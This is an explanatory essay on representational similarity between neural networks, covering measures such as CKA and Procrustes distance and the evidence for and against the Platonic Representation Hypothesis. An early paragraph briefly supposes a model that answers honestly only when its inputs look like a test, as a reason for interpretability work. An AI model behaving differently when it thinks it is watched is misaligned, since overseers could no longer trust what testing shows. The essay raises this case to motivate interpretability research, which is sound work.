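# Do larger neural networks converge on the same internal representations?

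## What a representation is and how two are compared

A neural network turns each input, such as a sentence, a photograph or a sound, into long lists of numbers on the way to producing an output. Each list is called a representation of the input. Researchers have compared the representations of separately trained networks since the mid-2010s and have often found them similar, though far from identical (Quanta Magazine, *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality*, 2026). A few studies found more similarity among stronger networks than among weaker ones. In the best-known statement of the idea, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks trained on different data, and even different kinds of data, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

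Whether networks converge could affect how much of what we learn about one model applies to another. Suppose two companies each train a language model using their own data, engineers and training recipe. A team spends a year working out where the first model represents that a user's claim is false, and how to strengthen or weaken that signal. If the two models store what they have learned in much the same form, the team may now know a good deal about the second model too. Otherwise, the findings apply only to the first model, and someone has to start again with every release.

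This matters most when behaviour can't distinguish two models. A model that answers honestly in general and one that answers honestly only when its inputs look like a test can give identical answers throughout testing. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of the field, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) note that two models with matching outputs may have quite different representations, and that a match on one set of inputs may only mean that those inputs were easy. Anyone who wants to know what a trained system is aiming at therefore has reason to look inside it. This work is slow and expensive, and how often people must repeat it depends on how similar models are internally.

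### Representations, directions and the tools built on them

A network computes in steps called layers. Each layer takes in a vector (a list of numbers) and puts out another. A representation is the vector a given layer puts out for a given input. For example, if an image classifier has 512 neurons in its tenth layer, its representation of a dog photograph at that layer is a list of 512 numbers. The number of neurons in a layer is called its width.

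Language models add a complication because they split text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and compute a separate vector for each. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer adds its result to a running total for each token, called the residual stream. A model's representation of "bank" at layer 20 usually means the residual stream at that word after twenty layers have added their results. To get one vector for a whole sentence, researchers either average over the tokens or take the last one. This choice can decide the result of a comparison. When Huh and colleagues compared language models with image models, they found no strong sign of agreement using the last token alone, and they used averages.

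A feature is a property of the input that the model represents: that a text is in French, say, or that a film review is favourable. Features often correspond to directions. A direction is a line through the space of possible vectors along which some property varies, so that glowing reviews lie towards one end and scathing ones towards the other. (Researchers also look for features in bulk, with small networks called sparse autoencoders that rewrite a representation as a sum of many directions.)

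Two kinds of tool depend on directions. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained to predict a property from the representation alone. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) trained a probe on the last layer of BERT, a Google language model from 2018, to tell positive sentences from negative ones. It was right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A steering direction is a vector added to the representation while the model is running, in order to change its output. Adding the direction for favourable sentiment, for example, should make the model's description of a restaurant more positive.

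Both tools are lists of numbers, with one number for each coordinate of a particular model's space. They can't be meaningfully applied to a different model until someone works out how the two models' coordinates correspond.

### Why the raw numbers cannot be compared

The simplest obstacle to comparing two networks' representations is that their layers may differ in width. The standard version of BERT has 768 neurons in each layer and a medium-sized version has 512, so subtracting a vector in one from a vector in the other is undefined. Even when the widths match, the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect neuron 17 in one network to correspond to neuron 17 in another.

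Rotation is a deeper problem. Rotating all the vectors together about the origin can change every coordinate, but it leaves the distances and angles between them the same. Here is an invented example with five words in two dimensions.

| Word | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| cat | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (2, 0) |
| wolf | (1, 2) | (−2, 1) | (1, 12) |
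| car | (5, 0) | (0, 5) | (5, 0) |
| bus | (6, 0) | (0, 6) | (6, 0) |

In model A, the horizontal axis runs from animals to vehicles and the vertical axis from tame to wild. Model B is model A rotated a quarter-turn anticlockwise. The rotation changes all ten numbers and puts the two vectors for "dog" at right angles, which within a single model would suggest two unrelated words. But the distances between words stay the same. Dog and cat are 1 apart in both models, and wolf and bus are 5.39 apart in both. Model C is model A with every vertical coordinate multiplied by six. Only the wolf moves, because it is the only word with a nonzero vertical coordinate.

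A crude probe for vehicles in model A tests whether the horizontal coordinate is above 3.5. On B it picks out nothing, because B's vehicles lie along the vertical axis, but undoing the quarter-turn would fix it. On C it works unchanged. Adding the steering direction (0, 2) in A moves "dog" exactly onto "wolf", but in C the result is ten units short of "wolf" and still closest to "dog". Even in this example, whether A and C have "the same" representation depends on what one wants to do with it.

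### The measures

To get around the problem of coordinates, researchers usually compare each model's representations of different inputs with one another, then compare the two sets of results. Ilia Sucholutsky, an AI researcher at New York University, described this to Quanta Magazine as "measuring the similarity of similarities". Much of the literature calls the result "representational alignment", but "representational similarity" is the safer term because "alignment" also means fitting a system's aims to human intentions.

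To compare two language models, researchers can give both the same n sentences. To compare a language model with an image model, they use n captioned photographs, giving the captions to the language model and the photographs to the image model. The first model's representations form a table of numbers X, with a row for each input and a column for each coordinate, and the second model's form a table Y. X and Y may have different numbers of columns. For most measures, researchers first subtract each column's average, so that shifting all of a model's points by the same amount doesn't affect the result.

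The starting point for several measures is the table of pairwise similarities, or kernel. Its entry for inputs i and j is the inner product of their vectors:

K(i, j) = xᵢ · xⱼ

Before the averages are subtracted, the dot product of dog and cat is 1×2 + 0×0 = 2 in model A and 0×0 + 1×2 = 2 in model B. A rotation doesn't change any entry in the table.

Linear CKA (centered kernel alignment) treats the two models' kernels, K and L, as two very long vectors and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

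CKA = Σ K(i, j) L(i, j) / √(Σ K(i, j)² × Σ L(i, j)²) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

The sums run over all pairs of inputs, and ‖M‖ means the square root of the sum of M's squared entries. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed linear CKA for comparing networks. The score lies between 0 and 1. It stays the same if either space is rotated or scaled evenly in all directions, but changes if one axis is stretched more than another. Models A and B score 1. Models A and C score 0.52, and as the vertical axis grew longer the score would fall towards 0.36, even though every word would keep the same nearest neighbour. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) reports that duplicated or redundant features also change raw linear CKA, so two networks can have a low score and still match exactly in other respects.

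Representational similarity analysis, RSA for short, came out of neuroscience. List the distances between all pairs of inputs in each model, and correlate the two lists:

RSA = correlation of (d(1, 2), d(1, 3), …) in X with the same list in Y

RSA usually uses a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the distances from shortest to longest. Any distortion that keeps that order leaves the score at 1. The order differs between A and C. For example, dog to wolf is the third shortest of the ten distances in A and the seventh shortest in C. The rank correlation between A and C is 0.67, but an ordinary correlation of the same distances is 0.39, so an "RSA score" is hard to interpret without knowing which correlation was used.

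Canonical correlation analysis, or CCA, allows far more. It looks for a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate as strongly as possible, then for a further pair uncorrelated with what it has already found, and so on. The usual score is the average of these correlations:

ρ₁ = max over u, v of corr(Xu, Yv), and CCA = (ρ₁ + … + ρ_d) / d

where d is the smaller of the two widths. Any invertible linear map of either space leaves this unchanged, stretching included. Model C is exactly such a map of model A, so the score is 1.

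Procrustes distance is what remains after the best possible rotation or reflection of one cloud onto the other:

d(X, Y) = min over rotations Q of ‖X − YQ‖

If both clouds are scaled to the same overall size, the squared distance runs from 0, for a perfect fit, to 2. It is 0 between A and B and 0.44 between A and C. The Procrustes distance is one of several measures with a proven link to what probes can extract. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) shows that the distance between suitably normalised representations limits the average difference, over reading tasks, in what a decoder gets out of them, and that this average difference also limits the distance.

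The mutual nearest-neighbour score throws the distances away. For each input, find its k closest neighbours in the first model, N(i), and in the second, M(i), and average the share they have in common:

score = (1/n) Σ |N(i) ∩ M(i)| / k

With k = 1, the dog's nearest neighbour in model A is the cat, the cat's and the wolf's are both the dog, and the car and the bus are each other's nearest neighbours. All five nearest neighbours are the same in B and C, so A scores 1 against both. With k = 2, the car replaces the wolf in C as the second neighbour of both the dog and the cat, and the score for A and C falls to 0.8.

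| Measure | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour score, k = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neighbour score, k = 2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Mean canonical correlation | 1 | 1 |
| RSA, rank correlation | 1 | 0.67 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.52 |
| Procrustes distance, squared (0 is a perfect match) | 0 | 0.44 |

So A and C are identical or only moderately alike, depending on the row, and none of the rows is a mistake. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates two things that such scores can track: which items are related, and how far apart the related items are. The neighbour score depends only on which items are neighbours. CKA, RSA and Procrustes distance also depend on how far apart the items are, which the stretch in model C changes.

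Huh and colleagues chose the neighbour score as their main measure after trying CKA, which showed only a very weak trend, even between models trained on the same kind of data. They argue that CKA counts every pair of items, and that it may not matter much whether two models agree on exactly how similar an orange is to Bill Gates. That seems reasonable, but it also means that a high neighbour score doesn't show whether the models agree on the distances between clusters.

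### How the measures behave on real networks

Kornblith and colleagues devised a test that any sensible measure of similarity should pass. They trained ten image classifiers of identical design from different random starting points. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another, which should be the one at the same depth. Linear CKA identified the correct layer 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and mean canonical correlation 1.4%. On transformers, every measure they tried did reasonably well, so canonical correlation's low score on these image networks shouldn't be generalized to all networks.

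CKA can also miss serious damage to a model, as Ding and colleagues found with BERT. They deleted the principal components of its last layer, the directions along which the representations vary, starting with those of least variation, and compared each damaged copy with the original. Their baseline was the distance between two BERTs that differ only in their random starting point. Measured by CKA, the damage did not exceed this baseline until 97% of the components were gone, when the sentiment probe's accuracy had dropped from 80% to 63%. Procrustes distance exceeded its baseline at about 85%, with the probe at 70%, and a weighted form of canonical correlation did so at about 55%, with the probe at 75%. But weighted canonical correlation failed a different test by putting the seventh layers of two BERTs with different random starts further apart than the seventh layer and any other layer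 of the same BERT.

CKA is insensitive because its formula weights each direction in proportion to the variation along it, so a few directions with large variation determine the score, as the wolf's axis does in model C. This is a serious limitation for anyone hoping to carry a probe from one model to another. The property of interest may lie along a direction with little variation, and two models could then have a CKA close to 1 but represent that property differently.

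Williams, Kornblith and colleagues point out in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) that the usual scores from CCA, RSA and CKA do not obey the triangle inequality. Even if model A is close to model B, and B is close to C, these scores do not guarantee that A is close to C. Procrustes distance is a true distance, so A and C can be no farther apart than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C.

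### How much freedom to allow the map

Every measure of similarity depends on a decision about which differences between two models' representations to ignore. This means deciding which maps can be applied to one model's space before checking whether it matches the other's.

A rotation, which here can include reflections and reorderings of the neurons, preserves all distances and angles. A rotation combined with a change of overall scale preserves angles and the ratios between distances. An affine map, which is any matrix plus a fixed offset, can also stretch and shear the space, changing both angles and distance ratios but keeping straight lines straight. A nonlinear map can bend the space as well. Each family contains the ones before it, so two models that match under a rotation also match under an affine map, but the reverse often fails.

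The more freedom the map has, the less a good fit proves. For example, some affine map carries any triangle exactly onto any other. If two networks each represent three words as points in two dimensions, a perfect affine fit is therefore no evidence that their representations are similar. A perfect fit by rotation would be evidence, because a rotation can match two triangles only if they have the same size and shape. With five words, the affine map has six numbers to adjust and ten to match, so a perfect affine fit begins to be evidence too.

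The problem is acute in language models, whose representations have thousands of dimensions. Kornblith and colleagues proved that if a measure is unchanged by every invertible linear map, it cannot distinguish between representations that are at least as wide as the number of inputs and whose input vectors are linearly independent. With a thousand sentences and two models of width four thousand, canonical correlation will give the highest possible similarity score almost regardless of what the models have learned. Allowing nonlinear maps makes the problem worse, since a flexible enough one can map any set of distinct points to any other set. Kornblith and colleagues rejected mutual information as a measure for similar reasons. It does not change under any invertible map, so in a fully invertible network it would be the same for every pair of layers.

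There is also a decent argument for a measure that ignores any invertible linear transformation. The next layer of a network begins by multiplying its input by a matrix of weights, so if someone transforms the representation by an invertible matrix A and the weights by the inverse of A, the output stays exactly the same. Kornblith and colleagues reply that these versions behave differently in training. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, learns faster along directions of large variation, and networks with different random starts end up with similar directions of large variation. Networks therefore have relative scale in common, and a measure that ignores it loses evidence of their similarity.

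I think the transformations a comparison should allow depend on its purpose. A test of whether two networks have the same geometry should allow little more than a rotation. Someone who plans to use a linear map to transfer a probe between networks, or to feed the output of one model's early layers into another's later ones (a technique called model stitching), can also allow stretching and shearing, provided the map still works on inputs that weren't used to fit it. Allowing more transformations makes a match weaker evidence of similarity, but testing the map on new inputs restores much of that strength.

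### Above chance, high, and rising

Writers on convergence easily confuse three claims that need separate evidence: that two models' representations are more similar than chance would explain, that they are very similar, and that their similarity grows as models get larger or more capable.

Agreement above chance is the weakest of these. Chance here means the score two models would get if their items were paired at random. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the average neighbour score for unrelated representations is k/(n − 1). With five words and k = 1, that is a quarter, which makes the perfect scores above less impressive. Huh and colleagues compared images and captions with k = 10 and 1,024 items, where chance is about 0.01. For CKA, the chance level also depends on the width of the models and needs a correction.

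Close agreement is a much stronger claim than agreement above chance. In the comparison of images and captions, a score of 0.2 would be twenty times the chance level, too high to attribute to luck. Yet it would mean that, on average, the two models share only two of each item's ten nearest neighbours.

Representations converge if their similarity rises as models grow. A pair of small models and a pair of large ones could both score 0.9, which would be high similarity without convergence. If the score instead rose from 0.05 to 0.10, the models would be converging but would still have little in common. Kornblith and colleagues found that the CKA between image classifiers approached 1 as their layers grew wider. But Gröger and colleagues show that the CKA of unrelated representations also rises with width, so we can't tell from the raw trend alone how much of the increase is real.

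The Platonic Representation Hypothesis claims that models' representations become more alike as the models scale up. The team with a year's worth of knowledge about one company's language model needs that model to agree closely with one particular other model, at the right layer and along the directions their tools use. A rising trend would be encouraging, especially if it appeared in comparisons between language models and not only between text and images, but the team could not infer from it whether their probe works on the second model today.

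## The Platonic Representation Hypothesis and its first evidence

The earliest studies compared nearly identical networks. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four copies of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, on the same labelled photographs, changing only the random starting point. All four classified just under 59% of the test images correctly. The team then looked for matching neurons, the most literal sense in which two networks could have the same representation. For each neuron in one network, they searched the same layer of another for the neuron whose activity correlated with it most strongly.

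In the first layer, 17% of neurons had no partner with a correlation above 0.5, compared with 37% in the second layer, 63% in the third, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth. But a neuron without such a partner might still be a mixture of a few neurons in the other network. Li and colleagues could predict a first-layer neuron from an average of 4.7 neurons in the other network, and a second-layer neuron from 2.5. Their predictions were poor in the deeper layers, and they didn't fully understand why. They concluded that the networks shared small groups of dimensions but spread them over their neurons differently. Models A and B in the five-word example differ in the same way, since one is a rotation of the other.

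In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues compared whole layers using CKA and found much more agreement, which increased with network width. Early layers reached high scores at smaller widths than late layers did. Early layers, unlike later ones, were also similar between a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in 10 categories, and one trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. Even between networks trained on the same pictures, the agreement just before the output covered only about 10 of the layer's 64 dimensions. CIFAR-10 has the same number of categories, so the networks may have had little in common at that point beyond what the task required.

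*Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) describes two extreme possibilities. In the "snowflakes" scenario, every training run produces a network whose internal representations are incompatible with those of other networks. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after Tolstoy's line that happy families are all alike, all successful networks learn roughly the same representations. If the Anna Karenina scenario is right, the early layers of one good network should work inside another, and the early layers of a better network should improve a worse one.

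They tested both predictions by stitching the early layers of one image classifier to the later layers of another, training only a single simple layer at the join. When the two networks differed only in their random start, stitching added at most about 3 percentage points of error. When one had learned from labels and the other without them, it added at most about 5. Early layers trained on 25,000 images improved a network trained on 10,000. Early layers from an untrained network did badly, which suggests that the joining layer alone didn't account for the stitched networks' accuracy.

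These were all image networks, and the two in each test usually had the same architecture. Successful stitching may also show only that one network can use another's representation, not that the two representations are the same. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that in small networks they could stitch together layers from very different depths and still get high accuracy, provided the layer supplying the representation came later in its own network than the layer receiving it. They suspect that the joining layer sometimes finds a different representation that happens to give similar results.

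### The hypothesis and its four claims

Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola, then all at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began meeting in early 2023 to discuss how scaling might affect models' representations. ChatGPT was a few months old. Larger models trained on more data clearly did better at many tasks, but the reason was unclear, according to Quanta Magazine. The group published its answer in 2024 as a position paper, a conference paper that argues for a view.

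Huh and colleagues hypothesize that networks that differ in objective, data and even modality (the kind of data, such as text or images) are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". By reality they mean the events in the world that produce the data, and a statistical model of it would capture how likely those events are to occur together. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things outside. In the hypothesis, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and models trained on them learn to represent the things that cast them.

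The sentence contains four claims, and some could be true without the others:

- Separately trained models have similar representations.
- The similarity increases as models become larger and more competent.
- This happens across modalities, so that a model trained only on text comes to resemble one trained only on images.
- What the models are approaching is a statistical model of the world.

The Anna Karenina scenario covers successful models being alike. Huh and colleagues add that what they have in common reflects reality.

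The claim about modalities matters because it helps rule out a less interesting explanation. When models learn from the same dataset, the stronger ones may be more alike simply because they are better at picking up that dataset's quirks. Similarity between models trained on different data is harder to explain this way, and similarity between a text model and an image model is harder still.

The claim about what representations converge to is the hardest to test, because similarity scores compare models with each other and not with the world. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations agree but rejects the Platonic explanation. One of its objections is that a probability distribution over events isn't a representation, so representations couldn't converge to it. Huh and colleagues do refer to a representation of that distribution and offer one mathematical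 candidate for it, which partly answers the objection.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If a model's internal state responds both to dogs and to wolves seen from far away, it could represent "dogs" or "dogs or distant wolves". Measuring the model's similarity to another model can't settle which, since the other model might have the same ambiguity. The objection seems right, but it matters less for carrying a probe from one model to another. For that purpose, it is enough that the two models' representations match, even if what they represent is unclear.

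### Image models against image models

Huh and colleagues first tested whether more competent image models are more alike. Their 78 models consisted of 17 vision transformers, which apply the design behind language models to images, and 61 networks of two older standard designs, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. Many of the ResNets had been trained on unusual data, including computer-generated images, and one was untrained.

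To measure competence, they used VTAB, a benchmark of 19 image classification tasks. They trained a linear probe on each model's representations for each task, and counted the task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best result among the 78 models. They then grouped the models by how many tasks they solved and averaged the neighbour scores between models within each group, using k = 10 and 1,000 photographs from Places-365, a dataset of scenes. Groups that solved more tasks had higher average scores. The strong models formed a tight cluster, while the weak ones varied more.

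This result is better evidence about competence than about size. Forty-nine of the 78 models were ResNet-18s, which are all the same size and differed here in their training images. A model trained only on synthetic images may both do badly on VTAB and differ from other models because of those unusual images. The trend is real in this collection, but it doesn't show that making an ordinary image model larger would bring it closer to the others.

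Later work has also complicated the link between competence and convergence. In *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, Hebart (2026) broke down the similarities that 162 image models find among objects into a small number of dimensions, then estimated how often each dimension reappeared across models. Some dimensions were nearly universal, but differences in size, performance, architecture, training objective and training data did not explain why. This makes competence look less like a general explanation for what image models have in common, but it does not directly contradict the earlier evidence, because models could come to share more neighbours without sharing more of these dimensions.

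*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also objects that the relation between performance and similarity appears only with the neighbour score. Huh and colleagues' own checks give mixed evidence on this. Most of the measures they tried across the 78 image models correlated strongly with one another, but they had moved away from CKA because it showed so little trend.

### Comparing a text model with an image model

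A language model and a purely visual model have no inputs in common, so researchers compare them using paired items, such as pictures and their captions. For example, they might give the language model the words "apple" and "orange" and the image model a picture of each fruit. They would then check whether the vectors for the two words are about as close together as the vectors for the two pictures, rather than directly comparing the vector for the word "apple" with the vector for the picture of an apple.

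Huh and colleagues applied this to 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and their captions, using the neighbour score with k = 10. For a picture of a lighthouse, the score depends on how many of its ten closest pictures have captions among the ten closest to the lighthouse caption.

The method doesn't specify which layers to compare, so Huh and colleagues computed the score for every pair of layers, one from each model, and kept the highest. This is understandable, since nobody knows in advance which layers of a text model and an image model should be most alike. But the highest score tends to rise with the number of pairs compared, even if the models are unrelated. Larger models usually have more layers, so they could score higher by chance. Gröger and colleagues later re-tested the trend with scores that correct for chance.

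The language models, eleven according to Quanta Magazine, came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. The image models were vision transformers trained in four ways. Some had learned to classify labelled photographs, and others to fill in missing parts of an image. Meta's DINOv2 models had learned to represent images without labels or text, and OpenAI's CLIP models had learned from images with captions.

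Huh and colleagues ranked the language models by how well they predicted text from the web. Better language models were more similar to the image models, and the relation was roughly linear. Better image models were also more similar to the language models. CLIP scored higher than models trained on images alone, as expected, since it had also learned from text. Its similarity fell after further training to classify photographs. The evidence that separate training leads to similar representations therefore has to come from models such as DINOv2, which learned from images alone.

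They also tested whether language models with representations more similar to DINOv2's do better on two tests that don't involve images. In HellaSwag, a model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday situation, and GSM8K consists of school-level mathematics problems. They added newer models for this comparison, including Llama 3, Gemma and Mixtral. HellaSwag scores rose in a straight line with similarity, while GSM8K scores stayed low over much of the range and then climbed sharply.

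These plots fit the hypothesis, but they don't show that resembling an image model helps a language model do mathematics. Larger models with more training do better on nearly every test. If they also become more similar to DINOv2 for some other reason, similarity and mathematics scores will rise together anyway. To test whether similarity itself helps, one would need to compare models of equal size and training that differ in their similarity to image models.

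### Captions and colours

A caption usually leaves out most of what is in a picture. If this partly explains the low similarity scores between text and images, more detailed captions should raise them. Huh and colleagues tested this with a dataset of photographs that have very long descriptions. They had Llama 3 summarise each description at several lengths, then compared the language models' representations of the summaries with the image models' representations of the photographs. Longer summaries gave higher similarity.

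The result supports the idea that missing information accounts for part of the gap, but it isn't quite conclusive. A longer caption also gives the language model more tokens to average over, which could make its representation steadier regardless of what the extra words mean. Lengthening the captions without adding information about the picture would help control for this.

The colour study looked for the same structure in a much smaller domain. Earlier researchers had found that language models arrange colour words in roughly the way people perceive the colours, with red nearer to orange than to blue. Huh and colleagues repeated this with 20 colour words. They put each word into three short sentences, averaged the representations from a language model, and measured the distances between words. They then placed the words in three dimensions, preserving these distances as closely as possible.

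For images, they sampled 300,000 pairs of pixels within four pixels of each other in CIFAR-10 photographs. They compared how often each pair of colours occurred together with how often it would by chance, and treated colours that often occurred together as close. After rotating and scaling the results to line up with a standard map of human colour perception, they found roughly the same arrangement from pixels as from words.

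The result is striking because the pixel counts involve no text and the language model has no access to pixels. This experiment also comes closest to testing the claim about the endpoint, since it compares both arrangements with a third measured independently in people. But it covers only 20 colour words, the comparison relies largely on looking at the plots, and the image representation is a table of counts, not a neural network. It shows that text and image statistics contain similar information about colour, but it doesn't test whether large models converge on such information for things less simple than colour.

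### What a score of 0.16 means

The highest similarity between a language model and an image model in the Wikipedia experiment was about 0.16. That is about sixteen times the chance level, but on average the two models shared fewer than two of each item's ten nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 indicates strong agreement, with the rest being noise, or poor agreement with major differences left to explain.

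Whether 0.16 is an impressive score depends on the highest score achievable. Among 1,024 assorted Wikipedia items, there may be no good reason to rank one picture tenth closest to a lighthouse and another eleventh, so even two excellent models could disagree. One could estimate the effect of such near-ties by comparing two image models of the same quality on the same pictures, or two sets of captions by different writers. A score of 0.16 would be impressive if those comparisons gave around 0.3, but poor if they gave 0.9.

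Some evidence now suggests that ordinary language models are less similar to image networks than training on text allows. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (LeCun, 2026) reports on a text model with 109 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). It was trained to represent two observations of the same scene similarly, rather than to predict the next word. The model was more similar to the image networks of DINOv2 and CLIP than any language model in the comparison, including ones with 72 billion parameters. On the same collection of text, next-word prediction needed 42 times as many training samples to reach the same similarity.

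So at least part of the gap comes from how language models learn, not from limits on what text can convey. The result also weakens the case for scale as the main cause, since the right kind of training did more than a several-hundredfold increase in size. However, knowing which observations belong to the same scene is useful information that ordinary language models don't get.

### Limits and a rival explanation

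Huh and colleagues discuss several objections to their hypothesis. The most obvious is that some information exists in only one modality. They doubt that language can fully describe the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, or that a picture can convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". For such cases they suggest a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which two models still become more similar, but the information their inputs share and the capacity of each model limit how similar they can become.

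They also expect convergence only among systems that must do many different things. A system that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane may have little use for the same representations, and a specialized system might do best with shortcuts that don't reflect reality in general. Some fields had not shown the same convergence by 2024. They give robotics as an example, because it had no standard way to represent the state of the world and its slow, expensive hardware limits how much data researchers can collect.

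Since then, researchers have found similar representations in models from some scientific fields. Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* describes a comparison of seven models that simulate atoms. The models organised atomic environments in much the same way despite differences in design and data. The Decoder's *Scientific AI models trained on different data are learning the same internal picture of matter* reports that a team at MIT found the same for 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins, some of which receive strings of characters and others three-dimensional coordinates. These findings extend the evidence beyond text and photographs, but only to models of closely related subjects. They don't show whether a protein model has anything in common with a driving system, or whether models used in robotics converge.

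The most serious objection to the hypothesis is that models may be alike because the people who build them make similar choices. Huh and colleagues point out that researchers often try to imitate human reasoning, which could push models towards human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Researchers also favour designs that run well on the available chips. Similar representations may therefore reflect these shared choices more than the structure of the world.

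The Wikipedia experiment does little to rule out this explanation. All its language models were transformers trained to predict the next word, and OpenLLaMA is a deliberate reproduction of LLaMA. Its image models were also transformers. The set of 78 image models was more varied, and Hebart found that neither architecture nor training objective nor dataset explained which dimensions recur across image models. This counts against the simplest form of the explanation, but it doesn't rule out the influence of something all 162 models share, such as training on photographs that people chose to take.

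Researchers' shared habits also explain why models are similar more easily than why similarity rises with capability. To explain the rise, the builders of more capable models would have to share more habits. That is possible, since the builders of the best models may copy one another's methods closely, but it needs separate evidence. The best test would be to train capable models by deliberately unusual methods and see whether they still end up alike. Huh and colleagues also discuss causes that don't depend on researchers' habits, including the pressure to solve many tasks at once.

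### How researchers received it

Isola told Quanta Magazine that half of the research community calls the hypothesis obvious and the other half calls it obviously wrong. *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (Mineault, 2026) describes it as highly influential and somewhat controversial. Neuroscientists have also taken an interest, because Huh and colleagues suggest that brains may be converging on the same representation as machines.

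One critic is Alexei Efros of the University of California, Berkeley, who has advised three of the paper's four authors. He objects that the Wikipedia pictures and captions contain very similar information by design, whereas most data has features that don't translate. He points out that people go to art museums instead of just reading the catalogue. The caption experiment partly supports his objection, since similarity fell as the captions became less complete. Jeff Clune, who worked on the 2015 study of matching neurons, doubts that any simple explanation will apply to systems with a trillion parameters.

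Christopher Wolfram, who studies representational similarity in language models at the University of Chicago, warned that a result from one dataset may not hold on others, especially more unusual ones. Other researchers have since repeated the comparison with larger datasets and newer models. Isola accepts that the question is far from settled, but he finds the cases where models converge more compelling than those where they may not, because he thinks science should look for universals. Efros would rather study the differences. Isola's approach makes sense for finding out what models can have in common, but estimating how likely two particular models are to agree also requires counting the cases where models don't.

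## Why larger models might converge

The cause of convergence affects whether it will continue and whether it will extend to models nobody has compared. If size alone makes networks similar, two companies' next, larger models should be more alike than their current ones, whatever else the companies do differently. If the similarity comes from the training data or the training objective (the quantity that training minimises), a company that changes either could make its models less like those of other companies.

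### More tasks, more capacity, simpler solutions

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence with scale. One is that every task a network has to perform, and every training example it has to fit, rules out some representations. Larger models usually train on more data and more varied tasks, so fewer representations are adequate for them. Next-word prediction counts as many tasks at once, because completing different sentences requires grammar, arithmetic and geography.

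The representations that work for a whole set of tasks are a subset of those that work for any part of it, but a smaller set can still contain representations that are very different from each other. A deeper problem is that tasks constrain a network's outputs, and a hidden layer can change a great deal without affecting them.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how much freedom this leaves in a very simple network, which multiplies the input by one weight matrix to get the hidden representation and multiplies that by another to get the output. Here too, an invertible matrix Q can transform the representation without changing any output, as long as the next weights undo it. The full set of solutions is larger still. They found weights that perfectly solved a task of placing items in a hierarchy of categories, while the items' hidden representations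 traced the outline of an elephant. They also showed that neither good performance on new data nor robustness to noisy inputs rules out such solutions. So more tasks should make networks' outputs more alike, but something else is needed for similar outputs to imply similar representations.

The argument from capacity depends on there being one best representation for a given training objective. Small networks may be unable to compute it, and may fall short in different ways. A large network can compute more functions and is more likely to get close, so two large networks should learn similar representations even if their designs differ. The assumption of a single best representation is weak, because a larger network also has more ways to produce the same outputs. With 10 hidden neurons, the matrix Q has 100 entries to vary, and with 1,000 it has a million. Capacity is therefore a better explanation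 for similar performance than for similar representations.

Huh and colleagues accept that two networks can fit the same data with different representations. A billion-parameter model, for example, might detect a dog differently from a million-parameter one. They argue that a bias towards simple solutions narrows the possibilities. Part of this bias comes from techniques such as weight decay, which penalises large weights, and part seems to arise in training without any deliberate penalty. They propose that the bias gets stronger with model size, so that larger models converge on a smaller set of solutions.

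This argument does bear directly on internal representations, and Braun and colleagues partly support it. In their networks, all the solutions with the smallest total weights have the same table of pairwise similarities, so their representations differ only by a rotation or reflection. Minimising the size of the hidden representations together with the output weights also leads to a single table, but a different one. The first table mixes the similarities among the inputs with the hierarchy of categories, while the second reflects the hierarchy alone. Two networks can therefore both be biased towards simple solutions and still have different representations, if their training favours different kinds of simplicity. Requiring networks to tolerate noise in their weights also left much less room for their representations to vary, and simulations of nonlinear networks followed the same pattern.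 These results don't show whether the bias towards simplicity grows with network size, which the argument also requires.

### When outputs do fix the representation

Researchers call a representation identifiable if the model's outputs determine it, up to some simple map. Language models come close to meeting the conditions, at least in their final layer. To predict the next word y after a text x, a model takes the inner product of its final representation f(x) with a vector g(y) for each word, and turns these scores into probabilities. The difference between two words' log-probabilities is therefore a linear reading of the representation:

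log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀))

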